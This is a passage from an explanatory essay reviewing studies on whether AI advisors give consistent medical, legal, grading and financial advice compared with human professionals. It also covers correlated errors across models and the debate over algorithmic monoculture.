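A model cannot tell a client's mistake from a change of mind without asking. The warning roughly halved the models' response to both, whereas the client's reply let them treat the two differently. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

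This test was a best case, because the researchers wrote the clients' replies and made them unambiguous. They also supplied the question, so the test does not show whether a model would ask it unprompted. Real clients may not know why their answer changed. An advisor with no memory of earlier sessions could not detect the change unless the client or the company supplied the previous answer.

### Similar symptoms, opposite advice

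Medical advice can also depend on what the client mentions. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a team led by Andrew Bean at Oxford gave each of 1,298 people one of ten medical scenarios. Each person had to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves at home. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their choice.

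| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used an AI model did no better than those who used other sources, mostly search engines. The models usually recognized the condition when they had the whole scenario, so a lot of their knowledge didn't reach users in the conversation. For example, one participant asked about severe stomach pain but left out its location and frequency, which pointed to gallstones, and the model suggested indigestion.

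The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes what two participants wrote to GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid hemorrhage (life-threatening bleeding around the brain). Both mentioned a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described "a terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o said to go to the emergency room.

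These two messages differed in substance as well as wording, though people often cite them as proof that trivial wording changes the advice. Only the second mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o's reply listed this as one of the reasons for urgency. A doctor might also respond differently to the two messages, but a good doctor who read the first would ask how the headache had started before recommending a dark room.

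The pair also can't show how often such reversals happen. According to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, the team examined only about 30 conversations in detail. Each participant had a single conversation, so some of the difference might have appeared even if the two had typed the same words. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the reason for the reversal isn't known (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

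The models were among the best available in late 2024, and OpenAI has since withdrawn its model that was tested. Bean thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, and this also worked in the financial test. OpenAI told reporters that its ChatGPT models in early 2026 were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version.

### The same patient in different words

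Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used GPT-4o to rewrite medical cases in four ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. After excluding cases where gender mattered, they swapped the patient's gender in one version and removed it in another. The other two versions made the patient sound more emotional or less certain. The researchers then asked five models whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

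Three doctors also judged each version of a case, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of the doctors who had read the original. In case some rewrites had accidentally changed the clinical content, they repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same.

| | Average change in accuracy after rewriting, in percentage points |
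|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The comparison favors the doctors because the researchers had removed every case on which the doctors' majority answer changed. On the full set of posts from an online medical forum, more emotional language reduced the doctors' accuracy by about 5 points and GPT-4o's by about 10. The figures also understate how often the models' advice changed, because an answer that went from wrong to right cancels out one that went from right to wrong.

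Hedging in a patient's message could lead the models to recommend more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the rewritten message said that the lunch was "possibly spicy" and might have contributed, all five models switched from recommending no test to recommending one, though the doctors saw no need for a test in either version. A cancer patient reported a week of trouble swallowing. When the rewritten message mentioned "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and a test, though the doctors still wanted both.

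These are older or smaller models, but the problem persists in later ones. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about medical treatments. The researchers gave the models the same clinical trial summaries each time and changed only the slant of the question, for example from "Does X work for Y?" to "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged whether each pair of answers drew the same conclusion from the evidence.

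The answers agreed 72.0% of the time when the questions had opposite slants, but two answers to exactly the same question agreed only 76.2% of the time. The slant therefore accounted for about 4 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. Some of the rest may come from the judging model, which sorted every answer into one of four categories.

The slant had a larger effect in longer conversations, where the imagined patient kept pressing the same view and agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. Replacing technical terms with plain language did not detectably change the effect.

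Adding irrelevant information may change AI advice more than rephrasing does. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini never changed their diagnoses across medically equivalent versions of 52 scenarios. But when the researchers added plausible, irrelevant details, ChatGPT changed its diagnosis in 30% of the altered scenarios and Gemini in 40%.

### The user's country and language

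An advisor can also be too consistent, by ignoring where a patient lives when that should change its advice. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which American guidelines on brain and spine imaging conflict with those of another country or region. In a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols favor a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones emphasize an early MRI.

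Without naming a country, the researchers asked three models, one each from the United States, France and China, which scan to order. Each model followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases, and still did so in 24 to 26 cases when asked in French. A test that only compared the two languages would have given them a good score for consistency.

Specifying which guideline to use didn't solve the problem. The models answered correctly in 77% to 87% of cases when the guideline was American, but in only 30% to 37% when it came from elsewhere. Attaching the full text of the guideline raised accuracy on the non-American ones to 80% to 90%. The models dated from early 2025, and later ones may be more accurate with foreign guidelines, but supplying the local text is a simple precaution.

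The language of a medical question is, on its own, a poor guide to the right answer. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. A drug acts on the body the same way in all three places, but screening guidelines may differ.

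Bui and colleagues also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should match across languages or adapt to the culture. Anthropologists favored adaptation. Medical professionals and language technology researchers were divided. Nobody has yet tested which approach leads patients to better decisions.

### Advice that depends on who seems to be asking

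An AI advisor may also adapt to what it can infer about the client. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting smoking on behalf of twelve invented people, who differed in their stage of life, smoking history and claimed expertise. The 2,880 answers varied with who appeared to be asking. Because several characteristics changed at once, the researchers couldn't attribute the differences to age or expertise alone.

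Some of that variation is desirable, since a heavy smoker may need different help from an occasional one. Yousefi and colleagues therefore tested an instruction that sets a "factual floor", a list of core medical facts that every client should hear when they are relevant. The model can still adapt its tone and vocabulary.

A model can treat clients differently because of how the clients write, even if they don't describe themselves. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models changed their answers based on features of the user's language associated with social identity. This happened in advice on medicine, law, government benefits and salaries, and even on factual questions where identity should make no difference. A client who gets worse advice for this reason has no way of noticing.

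Personalizing an AI's arguments can change how much it influences people even when its recommendation stays the same, so a test that compares only recommendations would miss the effect. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three similar stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's values and background, 59.2% of participants reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Participants did not rate the personalized AI as more correct or more trustworthy.

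### Tailoring or inconsistency?

We can usually tell legitimate tailoring from inconsistency by asking whether a competent professional would accept the changed fact as a reason to change the advice. The table applies this test to some of the cases above.

| What changed | A reason to change the advice? |
|---|---|
| The headache came on suddenly | Yes |
| The patient says that lunch was "possibly" spicy | No |
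| The hospital is in France, where the guideline differs | Yes |
| The question is in French | Not by itself, so the advisor should ask where the patient is |
| The client gives a new answer about financial risk | Yes, if the client confirms it |
| The smoker claims to be an expert | It may change the vocabulary, but not the core medical facts |

The rule depends on what professionals would accept as a reason, which is not always what influences them. For example, a colleague's diagnosis swayed the pathologists in Elmore's trial. If doctors take a patient less seriously because of how the patient speaks, an AI advisor that does the same is copying a fault.

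Advisors may also change their advice for a good reason but by too much. A client's new answer about risk is a reason to adjust a portfolio, but if only about a third of the change in the answer is likely to be real, it doesn't justify moving the portfolio 33 points before asking the client about it.

Testers can apply the rule by showing the two versions of a case to separate groups of professionals. Gourabathina and colleagues did this, but they acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two versions are medically equivalent. A doctor might recommend a visit for both patients but want one of them seen that day.

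## Are AI advisors more consistent than human ones?

Most consistency studies test either people or AI models. To compare the two, researchers have to give both the same cases, because agreement depends heavily on how difficult the cases are.

### Comparing like with like

Running one model many times measures how often it agrees with itself. A common mistake is to compare that rate with how often different professionals agree with each other, which can make the model seem more consistent than professionals even if it isn't. Pathologists in M-Path also agreed with themselves more than with each other, matching their own earlier readings 67% of the time and each other's only 55% of the time.

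An AI model can agree with itself across sessions much more often than it agrees with other models. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five models whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable deal if the other party could be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. At those rates, two sessions with GPT-5 would always give the same advice, and two with Claude would do so about 92% of the time. But a client who asked both models would get opposite advice 96% of the time.

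Models from the same company can also disagree. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models pick the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, a model departed from its own usual verdict in about 14% of runs, and the two models disagreed with each other 24% of the time.

There are two fair comparisons:

| Question | Test for people | Test for AI |
|---|---|---|
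| Does an advisor repeat its own advice? | One person judges the same case twice | One model answers the same case in two sessions |
| Do different advisors agree? | Two people judge the same case | Two models answer the same case |

An insurer that plans to replace 50 underwriters with one model may still want to compare the variation between the model's reruns with the disagreement among the underwriters, because its customers would experience that change. But much of the improvement would come from having a single decision-maker, since sending every file to the same underwriter would also remove level noise and stable pattern noise. Unlike a single underwriter, a model can price every risk, but that advantage doesn't show that its judgment is steadier than a person's.

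### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the materials came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Legally, only consistency with precedent should have mattered.

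Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent did not. GPT-4o, like the law students who had taken part in the same experiment, was influenced by precedent and not by sympathy. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students did so in 85%. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

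This experiment is closer to a rewording test than to a noise audit, because it shows that a legally irrelevant change affected the judges as a group, but not how often two judges disagreed about the same version. The human sample was also small, with about eight judges for each version. The judges' results came out in 2016, according to University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, so GPT-4o's training data may include descriptions of the experiment.

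### Which state's law applies?

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, is more informative about agreement. It used a problem that 61 federal judges had already answered. Each participant played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a lawsuit over a car accident. One court had to apply a fixed rule and the other a more flexible standard.

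GPT-5 followed the law every time, compared with about half the time for the judges. The judges did somewhat better with the fixed rule, but the difference could be due to chance. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* describes a lecture in which Posner said the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

If about half the judges followed the law in each version, two judges with the same version would reach opposite results about half the time. This should be compared with how often different models disagree, because comparing it with GPT-5's reruns would be the common mistake described above. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from different companies, both followed the law every time, so they always agreed on this problem, while two judges would agree only about half the time. Some other models made errors,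 so the result doesn't extend to every pair of models.

The problem suited the models because they could derive its answer from written law. Posner and Saran counted any departure from that answer as an error, but they acknowledged that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using discretion that the law allows. Federal judges also have clerks who can research technical questions like this one, so a judge working alone may make more mistakes than a judge's office would.

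### Sentences and fairness

Models seem to vary less than judges in sentencing, even though it has no single correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one involving rape and the other violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

Every model was also closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges were. The paper treats this average as a minimal standard of accuracy and suggests that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. But a model can meet this standard just by being consistent. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4. A model that always gives 6.5 years differs from it by only 1.5, although it is more lenient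 than three of the five judges. If the judges as a group are too harsh or too lenient, a model also scores better by sharing their bias.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, on cases where a legal rule conflicts with a fair result. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions were far less noisy but more rigid. People weighed the rule against fairness, while models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness, and models told to be fair disregarded the law.

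Having to give reasons or seeing precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. In the war crimes appeal, however, precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o. The effect of precedent on a model may depend on how it appears in the case, so a result from one legal task may not apply to another.

Models also varied less than people in two studies that did not focus on legal professionals. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They showed less random variation than human jurors but many of the same psychological biases. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers tracked people's fairly well and often clustered much more tightly, but the models appeared to favor governments and corporations more than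 people did. In both studies, the models' remaining errors could all be in the same direction.

How much these results favor the models depends on whether the variation was measured across repeated runs of one model or across several models. Repeated runs of one model should vary less than 123 separate judges, even if another model would give a very different sentence. A small spread across several models is stronger evidence, because it shows that a defendant's sentence wouldn't depend much on which model the court used.

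### Grading bar exams

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* compares agreement among language models with agreement among people. Three Thai bar examiners and three models graded the same 15 answers. Each grader had the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer, but not the other graders' scores. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but suits several raters and numerical scores. A negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

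| | Three examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 (10 answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 answers | 0.36 | 0.77 |

Overall, the models' grades were much closer together than the examiners', but the whole difference came from Question 2. Three candidates had reached the right conclusion on part of it without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules didn't say how serious this omission was. Examiner A considered the reasoning unusable and gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10. Examiners B and C considered it good and gave between 6 and 8. The models' grades ranged from 5.5 to 7. A candidate could therefore score about six points lower with Examiner A, on a three-question exam where the usual pass mark is 15 out of 30.

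Without Examiner A, the alpha for B and C was 0.76, almost the same as for the models. The models' apparent advantage therefore depends on one strict examiner, and a different group of three might have shown no gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.03 to 0.76. The examiners also didn't discuss their standards before grading, though doing so might have revealed the disagreement.

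Another 23 models then graded the same answers. Of the 26 models, 22 scored the disputed answers roughly as B and C did, and none consistently graded them as severely as A. The rules allowed either reading, so this agreement doesn't prove that A was wrong. But it suggests that asking several models for a second opinion may not reveal that a qualified person would disagree.

### Who needs long-term care?

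*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) found no clear advantage for models. The study used questions from Polish disability boards, which decide who qualifies for certain benefits. Eighteen physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models read invented descriptions of people with conditions such as autism or ADHD. They rated each person's level of functioning from 1 to 5, then said whether the person needed constant or long-term care.

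Wodziński and colleagues found no significant relationship between assessors' ratings of how well people functioned and the number of times they approved care, among either the experts or the models. One would expect more approvals for people rated as functioning poorly. The researchers concluded that both groups were inconsistent. This inconsistency is between an assessor's two judgments of the same person, rather than between answers to the same question in different sessions.

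The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The analysis used each assessor's total approvals, which can hide a sensible pattern in that assessor's decisions. For example, one assessor might give everyone low ratings but approve only the two worst cases, while another gives higher ratings but approves the worst five. Comparing their totals would suggest that low ratings lead to fewer approvals, even though both assessors approved the people they rated lowest. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a real relationship between ratings and approvals.

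The number of approvals varied at least as much among the models as among the experts. Each model judged the cases three times, and the standard deviation across all 21 runs was 2.68, compared with 2.00 for physicians and 2.21 for psychologists. This comparison is rough because each model judged two versions of every case, while each expert judged only one.

Physicians and psychologists rated people's functioning similarly, but psychologists approved care more often. In interviews, most psychologists counted communication and social contact among a person's basic needs, while most physicians thought mainly of physical needs such as eating and dressing. The models' approvals and definitions of basic needs were closer to the physicians'. A second opinion from a model might therefore match a physician's decision when a psychologist's would not.

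The models also scored higher on a questionnaire about willingness to admit mistakes, averaging 41 out of 45 compared with 29 for the experts. But higher scores did not go with more coherent decisions among either the models or the experts, so a model's modest tone is no sign that its advice is consistent.

### Investment advice

Financial researchers have given human advisers and AI models the same clients, but they have mostly compared what each recommended rather than how consistently they did so. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. Over 20 years, the extra caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested, with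 little reduction in long-term volatility.

The human advisers tended to recommend portfolios like their own, as the Canadian advisers did. Some models also did this, depending on the prompt. The habit creates noise, because two advisers with different portfolios will give the same client different advice. The models were more cautious on average, but that is a difference in bias and doesn't show whether they agreed with each other more than the advisers did. To find out, researchers would need to compare the spread of the models' recommendations for each client with the spread of the advisers'.

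Hens and Nordlie's *Study: LLM's in Risk Profiling* has the same problem. It compared ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard with bankers on ten clients' attitudes to risk, and found no significant difference between the models and the bankers in about half of the cases. But two groups can have the same average even if the members of one disagree far more than the members of the other.

### Does a model repeat itself better than a person?

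The closest evidence on this question comes from law school exams. Posner and four other professors had an AI regrade exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporate law that professors had already graded. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor* reports that the AI's grades correlated strongly with the professors', sometimes nearly as strongly as when a professor graded the same exams again after some time.

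In those cases, replacing the professor with an AI changed the ranking of students only a little more than asking the professor to grade again. But correlation ignores differences in overall severity, so two graders' grades correlate perfectly even if one gives every student ten points fewer. The comparison also doesn't show how well the AI would match its own earlier grades. Posner strongly suspects that AI is more consistent, because it doesn't get tired or let the first exams influence its grading of later ones.

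A model would probably give more consistent answers than a person if both repeated the task soon afterwards and the person had forgotten the first answers. But the M-Path pathologists waited at least eight months between readings, long enough for their standards to change, while a model tested twice in one afternoon has no time to change. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to retest the same AI service after eight months, with whatever version of the model it was then using.

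### Which tasks favor the models?

The evidence that models are more consistent than people is strongest when both get the same written facts and apply a clear legal rule. Models also vary less than judges when sentencing written cases, though that may be partly because the comparison is between reruns of one model and answers from many people. When grading bar exams, models agreed more than people did only where the rules left a gap.

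The disability assessments don't show that AI advisors are more consistent than human ones. Neither does Gourabathina and colleagues' study, in which rewording medical cases reduced the models' accuracy more than the doctors'.

No matched study seems to exist for pricing insurance or for lawyers' predictions of what a court will award. No study seems to have retested the same professionals and models on identical cases months apart.

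Matched studies also leave out much of what professionals do. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research comparing judges with algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. It finds mixed results and notes that experiments simplify the information a real judge would have. In court, a judge may notice remorse, which could be a good reason to treat two similar defendants differently, but tiredness or a defendant's manner may also affect the decision. A written file removes both the useful information and the distractions, so studies that rely on one can't show whether judges in a real courtroom would be more or less consistent than a model.

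## When is consistency the wrong goal?

If every doctor in a hospital prescribed aspirin for every illness, their advice would be perfectly consistent and often useless. According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, uses this example to show how an effort to reduce noise can go wrong. Critics of consistency also worry that a single AI advisor could give everyone the same wrong advice, that uniform answers hide disagreement among experts, and that rules leave no room for discretion.

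### The same mistake every time

In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether an answer can be trusted when a model gives it ten times in a row. They registered their plan before running the study, then had seven openly available models answer each medical question ten times. The table shows how well disagreement among the ten answers identified the questions a model got wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

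| Task | Score for detecting wrong answers | Gain in accuracy from skipping the least consistent half, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long patient records | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.69 | 10.3 |
| Questions about research abstracts | 0.58 | 4.9 |
| Where an emergency patient should go next | 0.56 | 4.3 |

Checking whether a model disagreed with itself could reveal its random errors, but not the ones it repeated. On the patient records, a model's agreement with itself averaged 0.94 when it was right and 0.77 when it was wrong. For the emergency patients, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, so wrong answers were almost as consistent as right ones. Eryılmaz and colleagues consider these confident, reproducible errors the most dangerous for patients.

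Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question from a small model with eight billion parameters and counted how often all eight agreed on a wrong answer. On a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed 746 times, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set, where the model did little better than guessing, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

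Wang and colleagues then gave the model documents that argued against its unanimous answer and asked it to reconsider. Across their tests, it abandoned 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. Challenging a model can therefore help identify wrong answers that repeating the question misses, although the model kept most of its wrong answers even when challenged.

A more consistent model may be a worse choice. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that among models with equal scores on medical benchmarks, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to known medical mistakes. "Self-consistent" here means applying a concept the same way across related questions, not repeating an answer to one question. The pattern appeared only between models. Within a single model, the topics it handled most consistently were not the ones where it made the most mistakes.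 The finding is therefore a reason to check a consistent model's accuracy, but not evidence that consistency causes errors.

Some ways of making an advisor consistent improve its accuracy, and others don't. Averaging several numerical recommendations reduces the total error, but fixing the random seed only makes the advisor repeat one noisy answer, so that answer's error becomes bias. With yes-or-no advice, always giving the most common answer can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it by the same amount on others. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question in 70% of sessions and to another in 30%, so it is right half the time overall. If it always gives its most common answer, it will be right every time on the first question and never on the second, which is still half the time overall. Eryılmaz and colleagues found that taking a vote among ten answers changed accuracy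 by just 0.15 percentage points.

Even so, a repeated mistake is easier to find and correct than an occasional one. A tester who asks a question once will catch an error that appears in every session, but has only about a 5% chance of catching one that appears in one session out of 20. Correcting the repeated mistake benefits every later client, but engineers first need an independent source of the right answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that existing methods for detecting a model's false statements actually measure consistency, and it recommends outside fact-checking or better training data for errors that a model repeats.

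### One mistake, many clients

Suppose an advisor is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions. If a client consults two independent advisors of this quality, both will be wrong on 1% of questions (0.1 × 0.1), so the second will contradict nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes. If the client instead asks a perfectly stable model with the same error rate in two sessions, both answers will be wrong on 10% of questions, and the second will contradict none of the mistakes in the first.

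Suppose any advisor, human or AI, has a 10% chance of giving bad advice on a particular problem. If 1,000 people with that problem consult 1,000 independent advisors, about 100 of them will get bad advice. If they all consult one AI model that always gives the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everyone does. The expected number of people who get bad advice is the same, but in the second case no client can discover the problem by comparing their advice with another client's.

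Making the model less stable would be a poor remedy, because two answers from the same model tend to have similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from scale. The correlation was 0.59 for answers from two different models.

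### Do different models make different mistakes?

Consulting a second leading model from another company helps less than one might hope, because leading models tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The errors of leading and openly available models had a correlation of only 0.07.

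For two advisors who are each wrong 10% of the time and whose errors have a correlation r:

probability that both are wrong = 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

| Second opinion | Correlation | Both wrong | First advisor's mistakes that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent advisor | 0 | 1% | 90% |
| Correlation as for a leading and an open model | 0.07 | 1.6% | 84% |
| Correlation as for two leading models | 0.42 | 4.8% | 52% |
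| Same stable model again | 1 | 10% | 0% |

The second row assumes, too generously, that the open model is as accurate as the leading one. If the open model is instead wrong 30% of the time, both models will be wrong on 4% of questions, hardly better than with two leading models. The open model will also contradict a correct first answer on 26% of questions, compared with 5% for the second leading model. A client who picks a weaker model for its independence will therefore get many false alarms.

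Other studies also found that models share errors, using different measures:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.
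- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

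Polling several models on a legal question can be less accurate than asking the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Questions that only one or two models missed may inflate that figure, and a few of the hardest questions were unfair because they referred to a document the models had not received.

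A client can't judge how independent two AI advisors are by their companies' names or by how different their answers sound. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning shared just as many failures on other tests. They also used a compression program to measure how much two models' texts had in common as sequences of characters. By this measure, the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The measure is new, but an advisory service could use something like it to choose a second model.

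A human professional who checks the advice will catch some shared errors. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a model trained on medical texts may have learned the habits of thought that mislead doctors, so hospitals need to test the model and the doctors on the same cases. Doctors can also be persuaded out of a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors were right on 70.8% of cases alone and 82.6% with AI help. They resisted 92% of the incorrect advice when they saw no supporting citation, but only 35% when they saw one. The doctors judged whether a citation was supportive, so some may have judged it so because they already found the advice convincing.

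### Is it wrong for everyone to use the same algorithm?

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, the result is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can reduce the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any of the ones it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one person each. If both use the same ranking, the second firm takes the next name on a list that may be mistaken. If they rank candidates separately, the second choice draws on new information, which can make up for the lower accuracy of the separate rankings.

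In 2022, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman raised a moral objection to an "algorithmic leviathan", a system that applies the same arbitrary standard across a whole sector, so that one person is turned away everywhere. As *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) explains, they argue that an arbitrary hiring decision isn't in itself a legal or moral wrong. A person rejected by one employer for a silly reason can still apply elsewhere.

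*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the most thorough reply. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Human recruiters also make similar mistakes to one another, such as underrating people with foreign accents, so replacing them with one algorithm may sacrifice less independence than critics assume. A single system can also combine many algorithms. In their simulations, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately.

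The argument about fixed numbers doesn't apply well to advice. When one candidate loses a job, another gets it, but one patient's wrong diagnosis doesn't give anyone else a correct one. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude more people when any number of decision-makers can choose the same person, as with film awards, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Their proposal to combine algorithms also works best if the algorithms make different mistakes, and the Colombian results show how much of the benefit is lost when the mistakes are similar.

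Creel has suggested that firms add some randomness to their screening so that the same applicants aren't always rejected. This might be fair for scarce jobs, but a patient gains nothing from a random chance of being misdiagnosed. *Systemizing Multiplicity* also cites evidence that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions. Giving clients access to several advisors that make different mistakes is a better way to address shared error, and each advisor can still be consistent.

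### What a uniform answer conceals

Disagreement among experts is useful information. If six surgeons out of ten would operate and four would wait, a patient who dreads surgery has a good reason to wait. An advisor that tells every such patient to have surgery is consistent, but it withholds the surgeons' disagreement, which might have changed the patient's mind. In Landon and colleagues' hospital cases, none of the AI systems mentioned that doctors often disagree about the decision.

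Random variation between sessions is a poor way to convey that surgeons disagree, because a patient who asks once sees only one answer. The advisor could instead tell every patient that surgeons are divided roughly six to four and explain what worries each group. This would make the advice both more consistent and more informative.

Knowing how experts are divided is difficult. A developer can ask a model the same question many times and report the split, but this measures the model's uncertainty rather than the profession's. For example, rerunning the models that graded the Thai bar exam would have given a candidate little warning of the one strict examiner. For common decisions, developers could survey professionals and give the model the results. For rare decisions, the model's split may be the best evidence there is. Eryılmaz and colleagues recommend using it to decide which answers need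 a closer look, but never as proof that an answer is right.

Variation can also help a profession learn. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. Suppose everyone picks whichever of two treatments has the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky start, people stop using it and never discover their mistake. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options. When the people were split into groups that couldn't see one another's results, society as a whole identified the better option more often, because the groups were unlikely to all have the same bad luck.

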